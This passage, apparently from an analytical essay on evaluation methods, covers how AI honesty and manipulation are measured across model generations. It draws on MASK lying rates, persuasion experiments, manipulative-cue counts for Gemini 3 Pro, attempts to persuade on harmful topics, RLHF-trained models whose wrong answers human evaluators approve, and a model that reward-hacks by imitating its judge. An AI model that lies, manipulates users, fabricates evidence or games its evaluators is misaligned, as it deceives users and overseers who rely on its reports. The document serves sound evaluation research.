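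Items on which a model has no identifiable belief can also change how models rank on honesty. Song, Ney, Menghini and colleagues (2026), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, tested Meta's Code World Model, which is built for programming. Judged on final answers, it scored 52.6% for honesty and Qwen3-Coder scored 52.0%. On normalised honesty, which excludes items without an identifiable belief, it scored 44.8% and Qwen3-Coder scored 48.4%. The order changed only because the Code World Model had more of these items, about 14% against 7%. Neither gap clearly exceeds sampling error, since the first is only 0.6 points and the confidence intervals for the second overlap.

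The text shown to the judge affects the result even more. Normalised honesty rose from 44.8% to 55.5% when the judge saw the Code World Model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because the model's knowledge often appeared only in the reasoning. A test of manipulation should show the judge only what the user would see, since hidden reasoning doesn't inform the user.

These choices matter when a company sets a limit on dishonesty. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set its limit at 50% and then released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. In the original MASK data, Llama-3.3-70B lied on 44.9% of all items but in 64.5% of clear cases, so whether it would meet a 50% limit depends on which items are counted.

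The judge also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time, disagreeing on about 20. Even so, three research groups gave Llama-3.3-70B similar honesty scores of 55.1%, 54.7% and 53.6%. But a developer that changes judges between model generations can't be sure that a difference of a few points comes from the model.

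### Consistent answers as a proxy for belief

MASK assumes that a belief recorded in a neutral conversation still holds under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change the belief. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. It gave up that identity only when they presented convincing evidence or used contrived prompts. If the instruction changed the model's belief, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie, but comparing that claim with a neutral answer would label it a lie.

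Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They excluded prompts that claim there is new evidence for a falsehood, because a model could reasonably update its belief. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, they also asked it whether it had lied, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had marked as honest or as lies. This suggests that GPT-4o usually still had access to the truth, but it doesn't distinguish lying from playing a role, because an actor would also admit afterwards that a line in a play was false.

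### Lying or playing a part

The definition of lying requires that the speaker intend to make someone accept the statement, and MASK does not check each reply for this intention. The prompts are supposed to create that intention by describing situations in which a false statement would mislead someone, but they don't show whether the model treats those situations as real.

Smith and colleagues describe a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent who must report to the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK counts the reply as a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction.

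Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to encounter MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, while the smaller Gemma model found them more plausible. When asked who would most likely write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have prompted the suspicion, so the models might not have had it during the test.

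If stronger models more often recognise that the scenarios are artificial, general capability affects the MASK score even after the belief check. A model may make more false statements if it treats a prompt as fiction, or fewer if it recognises a test. Neither change would show how the model treats a real user who relies on its answer.

A false statement made in role-play can still do harm. An invented statistic in a press release, for example, misleads its readers. But the person who requested the release knows what they asked for, so the model is helping that person deceive others rather than manipulating its own user. Evaluators who want to know how a model treats its users should report results from such prompts separately.

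### Misleading without the tested lie

A lie on MASK clearly misrepresents information, but the test covers only explicit false statements about one chosen proposition and deliberately excludes lies of omission. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths among the kinds of deception that other tests try to capture. A model could mislead a patient by answering a question about a drug's side effects with true statements about its benefits, but MASK would score this as an evasion, which counts in the model's favour.

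MASK can miss even false statements. In another item, the model works for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. One model admitted that they did, but invented the claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK scored the reply as honest because it tested only the proposition that the staff knew of the rodents. When Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole conversations, it often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest.

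They still expect MASK to reveal differences in propensity between models, because errors in individual labels matter less for that purpose. This is reasonable if the test misses a similar share of deception in each model. But a stronger model might be better at misleading people with true statements, and its honesty score would then rise because the test missed more of its deception.

MASK scores also don't predict other kinds of dishonesty well enough to stand in for them. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation across nine models between lying on MASK and faking compliance with harmful requests (−0.31, p = 0.42). With so few models, only a correlation of about ±0.7 or stronger would have been significant. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant link across 12 models between MASK honesty and success as the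 impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, so its honesty under pressure did not mean it was unable to deceive.

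## Separating manipulation attempts from persuasive success

Lying and caving are visible in a model's replies, whether or not anyone believes them, while persuasion tests measure the effect on the listener. Participants rate their agreement with a claim, read a model's message about it or discuss it with the model, and then rate their agreement again. Efficacy is the average shift beyond that of a control group, and it includes the effect of clear, factual argument. Two models could each move opinion on a rail project by ten points, one with accurate cost figures and the other with invented ones.

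### Why larger models persuade more

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on US policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count added 1.26 points, so a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10). Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters would add as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

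To find out why model size increased persuasiveness at all, the researchers scored the messages for length, vocabulary variety, readability, moral language and emotional language. They also gave each message a task completion score of up to 3, based on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasiveness. Once they adjusted for it, the effect of model size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant.

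For example, suppose that every coherent, on-topic message moves readers by 8 points and every other message has no effect. A small model that writes such a message half the time would average 4 points, and a large model that always does would average 8. The large model would be twice as persuasive, even though the two models' coherent, on-topic messages are equally well argued and equally honest.

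Task completion could account for the larger models' advantage, but the analysis doesn't establish that it does. The researchers did not randomly assign task completion, so it may be a proxy for something else that improves with size, such as the quality of the arguments. With only 24 models, a real effect can lose statistical significance. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis. The strongest models already had perfect task completion scores, so task completion can't explain any differences among them. Larger models may be more persuasive partly because they complete the task more often, and adjusting for task completion doesn't remove their advantage in practice. The result also provides little evidence about manipulation, since a message can complete the task with sound evidence or with scare stories.

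### Information, accuracy and speed

A model has more room to persuade in a conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models that argued for assigned political positions. Across all models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation using a uniform method. This appears to be the source of the 1.8-point figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

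Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that converses and follows instructions, mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, while the trend line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. Among all models post-trained by their developers, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Efficacy can therefore jump between releases of similar scale, and the jump alone does not show whether the newer release explains things better or misleads people more.

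The number of checkable claims a model made was the most consistent predictor of persuasion, explaining 44% of the variability across all conditions and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Prompting a model to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which casts a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

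The models persuaded people with information, but much of it was wrong. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely tracked those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the prompt asked for facts and 78% under the other prompts. Its claims were also less accurate overall than the older version's, by 12.53 points. In this case the more persuasive release misinformed people more, but researchers had to check its claims to learn this, because a model whose additional claims were all true could have shown the same gain in persuasiveness.

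False claims may have been a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness, but it raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points, which is too small a change to test how well falsehoods persuade. Stronger evidence comes from an analysis across all conditions, in which inaccurate claims had no additional positive link with persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

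Newer models are more persuasive than trained people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to a charity by 21.3 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

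Much of this advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It also became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with coached debaters. The researchers had not retrained the models or changed their goal. A developer that only shortened its chatbot's replies could record a similar drop in persuasiveness and mistake it for a drop in manipulation.

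The number of claims again predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' reports of whether a model misled them therefore can't replace checking the model's claims.

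Efficacy also depends on when researchers measure it. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A count of manipulative replies in the transcripts would have been the same at both times.

### Counting attempts in the transcript

To measure attempts separately, evaluators look at what the model wrote and ignore, for the moment, whether it worked.

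1. List the tactics that count as manipulative, with a definition and examples of each.
2. Put the model in situations with different instructions. It might have orders to use the tactics, a persuasive goal with no orders about tactics, or only the task of helping someone decide.
3. Have a judge, either a person or another language model, mark each reply for each tactic without seeing whether the listener changed their mind.
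4. Compare the judge's marks with human labels, both on replies it flagged and on replies it passed.
5. For each situation, calculate the share of replies that contain at least one tactic, and the share that contain each particular tactic.
6. Measure changes in belief and behaviour separately, against a control group.

The fifth step estimates how often a model attempts manipulation when it has the chance, and the sixth helps show how often those attempts succeed.

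Akbulut and colleagues measured both Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at manipulation and its success in persuading people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants stated a view on a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. Some then talked with Google's model for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a covert goal and either told it to use manipulative tactics (explicit steering) or told it not to deceive (non-explicit steering).

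The control group read cards with one-sided arguments and had no contact with the model. All participants then stated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

A judge model searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

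- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

These cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Each person saw several replies, so their chance of seeing a cue was higher. If cues appeared independently across five replies, 84% of people would see at least one under explicit steering, and 37% would under non-explicit steering.

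### More cues without clearly more persuasion

The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often people moved toward the side that the model or the cards favoured. A belief counts as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint.

| Domain | Change | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards only |
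|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy | Flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | Strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy, the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, but belief change did not differ significantly between the two kinds of steering. Under explicit steering, more than three times as many replies contained cues, but the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was only about 1 percentage point higher. Given sampling error, the real difference could be as large as about 6 points, so the cues may still have had some effect. But an evaluator who looked only at belief change would have been unlikely to notice how differently the model behaved.

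The pattern was different in finance and health. In finance, explicit steering strengthened significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering, but did not flip significantly more. In health, it both strengthened and flipped more beliefs. Under non-explicit steering, the model strengthened fewer health beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from other users, and participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics. Because efficacy is measured relative to the cards, more persuasive cards make the model look less effective.

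Individual cues correlated with belief change in different directions. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources. No cue correlated significantly with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. If the model used fear or guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, those cues would seem to backfire even if they had no effect.

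The study has three limits that matter for comparing model generations. It tested a single model, so it can't show whether a newer one manipulates more. The researchers counted cues only in public policy, where they had validated the judge. It is unknown whether cue rates differed in finance and health, where explicit steering worked better on some measures. Finally, the prompt always supplied a covert goal.

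In a smaller test, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini converse with a model that played the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering, and 1.9% when Gemini had no goal beyond helping the participant decide. The order matches the human experiments, but the two steering rates are more than twice as high. The researchers attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants. They could also prompt Gemini more adversarially when no real person was reading, so rates from simulated users are not interchangeable with rates from real ones.

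### How far to trust the judge

The judge agreed with expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. People also found these replies hard to judge. In a small sample from the harder set, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15) than with laypeople (−0.046), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

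Mistakes of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, because the gap is wide and the same judge scored both conditions. The 1.9% rate in the helpful condition also suggests that the judge rarely mistakes ordinary advice for manipulation. But if last year's model scored 8.8% and this year's scored 11%, the difference could easily come from borderline cases that experts would disagree about.

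### Requests to persuade on harmful topics

Testing whether a model can talk real people into violence would be unethical, but researchers can test whether it tries. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduces the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) for this purpose. APE counts as an attempt any content that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeds.

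The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as torture. A prompt tells the tested model to persuade a user of a statement. Another model plays the user, who initially disagrees, with a belief in the statement between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After each of three rounds, an evaluator model decides whether the tested model's latest message tried to persuade the user, and a separate check identifies refusals.

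GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but it refused every direct request for help with the same topics. Its safety training evidently covered helping with harmful acts much better than advocating them.

The evaluator matched the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, in a sample that deliberately included hard cases. When five different evaluator models scored the same GPT-4o conversations, the attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%, so changing the evaluator can change the score, as with MASK. The evaluator also couldn't measure persuasive effort, so APE can show that a new model attempts persuasion more often but not that it tries harder. When the evaluator rated effort on a 100-point scale, it did no better than chance and repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 85.

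An experiment by Kowal and colleagues gives good evidence that APE measures willingness more than ability. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its attempt rate rose from 67% to 100% on human trafficking and from 48% to 93% on mass murder. The fine-tuning mainly stopped the model from refusing and is unlikely to have made it much better at arguing.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in the preceding months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers had released more capable models, but attempts fell at two companies and rose at the third, so general capability can't by itself explain the changes.

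Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at low reasoning and about 25% at high reasoning, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. Gemini's rate fell to 75% when two sentences were removed from the prompt, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. A developer that tested one generation at low reasoning and the next at high reasoning could report a large improvement even if the model's behaviour at each setting had not changed.

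### Complying with a request and manipulating unasked

When a model persuades on request, the person who wrote the request chose the goal. APE measures how readily a model lets someone use it against a third party. That matters for misuse, but a model could refuse every such request and still flatter or frighten its own users to keep them talking. Another could write propaganda on demand but give its own users honest advice. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts differ from covert persuasion. They suggest that willingness to comply may correlate with misalignment, but they don't test this.

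APE also counts honest persuasion. Every model in the 2025 APE study tried to persuade users of harmless facts and opinions 100% of the time, which is what a helpful model should do on request. To turn APE into a test of manipulation, evaluators would need to check each attempt for false claims or manipulative cues.

The experiments on Gemini 3 Pro come closer to testing unprompted manipulation, because under non-explicit steering the model chose its own tactics, but not its goal. Only the simulated conversations with no persuasive goal tested what the model does when it is just supposed to help. Their rate of 1.9% is the most relevant figure for an ordinary user, though those conversations covered one domain and involved no real people.

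According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found a higher propensity to manipulate than in Google's earlier models but no evidence of greater efficacy. The average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think efficacy most likely did increase. The averages lean that way, but the data are also compatible with no increase. Efficacy is harder to measure precisely than attempts because each participant supplies many replies to score but only one change of belief on the topic.

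### How capability affects a count of cues

Counting attempts instead of successes keeps a model's persuasiveness from raising its score, but capability can still affect how many attempts the judge detects. A stronger model may manipulate more subtly, for instance by choosing which true facts to mention, and a judge that looks for open appeals to fear would miss this. Suppose an older model attempts manipulation in 20% of its replies and the judge catches 90% of the attempts. A newer model attempts it in 25% of its replies, but the judge catches only 60%. The measured rates would be 18% and 15%, so the more manipulative model would get the better score.

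A weak model can also have a low attempt rate because it fails at the task. In the 2025 APE results, Qwen3-32B often neither refused harmful requests nor attempted to persuade, and Kowal and colleagues could not tell whether it was hesitant or unable to produce the argument. A successor that argued more competently could have a higher attempt rate without being more willing. Reporting refusals separately from failed or irrelevant answers makes this difference easier to detect.

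Under explicit steering, a model that follows instructions better uses more of the cues it is told to use, while under non-explicit steering it pays more attention to the ban on deception and probably uses fewer. A new model could therefore look more manipulative in one condition and less so in the other just because it follows instructions better. Dividing one rate by the other doesn't correct for this. Gemini's non-explicit rate was 29% of its explicit rate (8.8/30.3). If a successor obeyed the explicit instruction twice as often and otherwise behaved the same, the ratio would fall to 15%.

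Longer replies have more room for cues. If each 50 words carried an independent 2% chance of containing a cue, 2% of 50-word replies and about 11% of 300-word replies would contain at least one. Evaluators can limit this effect by reporting cues per thousand words alongside the share of replies that contain one, or by holding both generations to the same length. The uncorrected rate still describes what users see, since they read the longer replies.

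The list of eight cues also omits false statistics, although misrepresenting information is a central form of manipulation. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted for facts, 38% of its claims were inaccurate, but a cue count could have missed them if the model didn't use fear, guilt or false urgency. Fact-checking would find these errors, but distinguishing lies from mistakes would still require checking what the model believes, as MASK does.

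To estimate how many manipulation attempts a judge misses, evaluators can have experts label a random sample of the replies it did not flag. In the example with measured rates of 18% and 15%, experts who read 200 unflagged replies from each model should find about 5 missed attempts by the older model and 24 by the newer one. Adding the missed attempts, as a share of all replies, to the measured rates gives the true rates of 20% and 25%. Evaluators can't make this correction with the harder validation set for the Gemini judge, because it contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The correction also depends on experts recognising subtle manipulation, so it leaves out any attempts that they miss too.

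## Measuring the wrong answers that human evaluators approve

In RLHF, a misleading defence of a wrong answer can earn the model reward if it persuades a human evaluator, whereas changing a participant's mind in a persuasion experiment has no effect on the model.

### Three rates from the same ratings

Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, f the share of those wrong answers that evaluators approve, and g the share of correct answers that they approve. Then

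approval rate = (1 − e)·g + e·f

approved errors, as a share of all answers = e·f

false-approval rate = f

Suppose an older model gets 40% of questions wrong, and evaluators approve 30% of its wrong answers. A newer model gets 10% wrong, and evaluators approve 60% of its wrong answers. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers from both models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40% | 10% |
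| Approval rate | 66% | 87% |
| Approved errors, as a share of all answers | 12% | 6% |
| False-approval rate | 30% | 60% |

Evaluators now approve half as many wrong answers, but they are twice as likely to approve a wrong answer when they see one. Neither change is visible in the approval rate.

The doubling need not involve any manipulation. Suppose the older model makes 40 errors per 100 questions. Of these, 30 are on easy questions, where evaluators approve 20% of wrong answers, and 10 are on hard ones, where they approve 60%. Evaluators approve 6 + 6 = 12 of the 40 errors, or 30%. If the newer model answers all the easy questions correctly, only the 10 hard errors remain, and evaluators approve 60% of them, even though they judge each kind of error exactly as before. The same selection effect distorts cave rates.

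### Comparisons that narrow the explanation

Evaluators can remove much of this effect by comparing only questions that both models get wrong. In the example, these are the 10 hard questions, and the false-approval rate is 60% for both models. If the models share too few errors, evaluators can instead match errors by difficulty, measured, for instance, by how often a fixed panel of other models gets each question wrong.

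Other comparisons hold the underlying model constant, or test whether persuasiveness has grown more for wrong answers than for right ones.

| Comparison | Effect of training on feedback | Effect of competence | Tendency to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generations, each on its own errors | Mixed with changes in size and data | Changes which errors remain and how well the model defends them | Not isolated |
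| One base model before and after training | Isolated | Training may add knowledge and writing skill | Not isolated |
| The same two versions, on questions both get wrong | Isolated | Writing skill can still differ | Not isolated without a count of misleading tactics |
| Wrong side against right side | Isolated only if tested before and after training | General persuasive skill largely cancels | Not measured, because the tester assigns the side |

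### Before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every automatic test.

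The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other, more general one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on simple tests of their own. Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version wrote them. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programming students had ten.

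| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | False-approval rate before | False-approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points and evaluators' mistakes rose by 7.4 points. These figures are enough to work out the change in approved errors. An evaluator's mistake is either approving a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, so

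change in approved errors = (change in approval + change in mistakes − change in correctness) / 2 = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

Nearly all of the 9.4-point gain in approval therefore came from wrong answers.

The false-approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. The reading task had a single wrong option, so both versions must have defended the same one, and only their arguments differed. This controls well for difficulty. The control is weaker for programs, which can be wrong in many ways, but the trained model's wrong programs were not always nearly correct. One of them passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained version's program.

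The sample contained about 100 shared errors per setting, which gives the 24.1-point rise in the first row a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Evaluators spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the others, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise either. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about 42.9% of answers before training and 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance. No one can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the results apply to hurried evaluators, and people with more time might catch more of the errors.

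As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on correctness. False approvals increased much less, so the flawed reward was probably responsible for the larger increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, the reading model in this control wasn't rewarded for its arguments. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which did not count as approval. The control therefore can't separate the effect of learning to mislead from the effect of learning to argue.

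Both versions of the reading model fabricated evidence for wrong answers. The untrained version's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes switched partway through from defending one option to defending the other. The trained version may have fabricated evidence more competently but no more often. The paper analyzes the fabrications qualitatively, so researchers would have to count them in both sets of answers to check this.

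### Training without access to the right answer

The main criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive any of the story. The model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

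They then repaired the reading experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they again limited access to the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on that access.

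Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't mention this choice. Their criticism makes the reading results poor evidence about RLHF when both the model and the reward model have the information they need. It doesn't invalidate the human ratings, since people did approve more of the trained model's errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward experiment, or the programming task, where the code truncated about a third of the problems.

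So no one knows how often people would approve errors after the repaired training. If the false-approval rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, the model's errors would have become more convincing, but approved errors would have fallen from 23.8% of all answers (51% wrong × 46.7% approved) to 19.7% (28% × 70.2%).

### Later training comparisons

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) counts misleading language directly in a model before and after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These counts come closer to measuring propensity than false approvals do, although empty rhetoric can be bad style rather than manipulation. Training on preferences does not detectably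 increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found no significant difference in faked compliance between models trained on example answers and models trained on preferences, but it compared only six models.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model as the judge instead of human evaluators. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics in three ways. In the first, the judge read only the solution. In the second, called debate, the judge also read a critic's objections. In the third, an automatic check of the final answer replaced the judge.

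When the judge read only the solution, reward kept rising while accuracy declined. The model also began to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Greater mathematical skill can't explain this increase, because accuracy was falling. The comments are better evidence of a changed tendency than a rise in approval would be, because the researchers could see the tactic in the text. However, human evaluators might notice and reject such comments, so the result may not carry over to RLHF.

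Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In terms of e, f and g, it is

MCC = (g − f)·√(e·(1 − e) / (A·(1 − A)))

where A is the approval rate. In the example with the older and newer models, the coefficient falls from 0.62 to 0.27, even though evaluators judge easy and hard errors just as before. A lower coefficient can therefore reflect rarer and harder errors instead of manipulation. Rarer errors can't explain the decline that Kenton and colleagues observed, because the model was making more of them.

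Debate kept the coefficient stable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on checked answers reached 77.3%. But the critic can mislead the judge too. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Evaluators who counted only approved errors would miss the correct answers that a critic had persuaded the judge to reject.

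### Persuasiveness on the right side and the wrong side

Another way to account for general persuasive skill is to have the same model argue for right and wrong answers. Let r be how often a judge accepts the model's answer when it argues for the right one, and w how often when it argues for the wrong one. If a single model argues each side equally often,

judge accuracy = 50% + (r − w) / 2

Better writing should raise both r and w. If w rises more, the model has improved especially at defending falsehoods.

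*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with GPT-4-Turbo and other models. The models argued about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. In consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, while in debate two models argued for opposite answers. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated several at a time and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge.

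With an AI judge, this selection helped lone consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer, so the judge became less accurate. In debates, it helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose. Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultants and 88% with debates. By the formula, 78% means that people accepted a consultant's answer about 56 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

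Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants improved more on the wrong side because RLHF had already made them good at defending right answers and left them poor at defending wrong ones. A ceiling effect can produce the same pattern. If r rises from 90% to 95% and w from 50% to 68%, the wrong side gains 18 points and the right side only 5, but the odds of acceptance roughly double on both sides. Evaluators should therefore compare odds as well as percentage points. Even a real difference would reflect capability rather than a tendency to manipulate, because the researchers told each model which side to take.

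Later results with people are less encouraging about lone advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%. If the consultants argued each side equally often, judges accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones (r − w = −2.5 points).

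The five experiments had 507 judgements in total, or about 100 each, so that difference is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. It is still far below the 56 points in the study by Khan and colleagues. Verified quotations may explain part of the gap, since Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate without them, but the topics and models also differed. The difference between r and w evidently depends on more than the model, so comparing two generations of models requires the same topics, judges and ways of checking evidence.

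*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models persuaded more when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments against their beliefs received higher ratings for quality. An honest mistake might therefore win approval more easily than a lie. Evaluators can separate the two by asking neutral questions like those in MASK. Suppose people approve 12 wrong answers per 100 questions from the older model and 6 from the newer one. When asked neutrally, the older model answers correctly in 1 of its 12 cases and the newer model in 3 of its 6. Approved errors would have halved, while approved answers that contradict the model's neutral answers would have tripled.

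## Building tests that do not depend on ability

Conditional metrics such as the cave rate exclude cases where a model lacked the relevant knowledge after the test has been run. Evaluators can also design the test so that every model can do both the acceptable and the unacceptable thing. A difference in scores is then more likely to reflect the models' tendencies.

### Easy items

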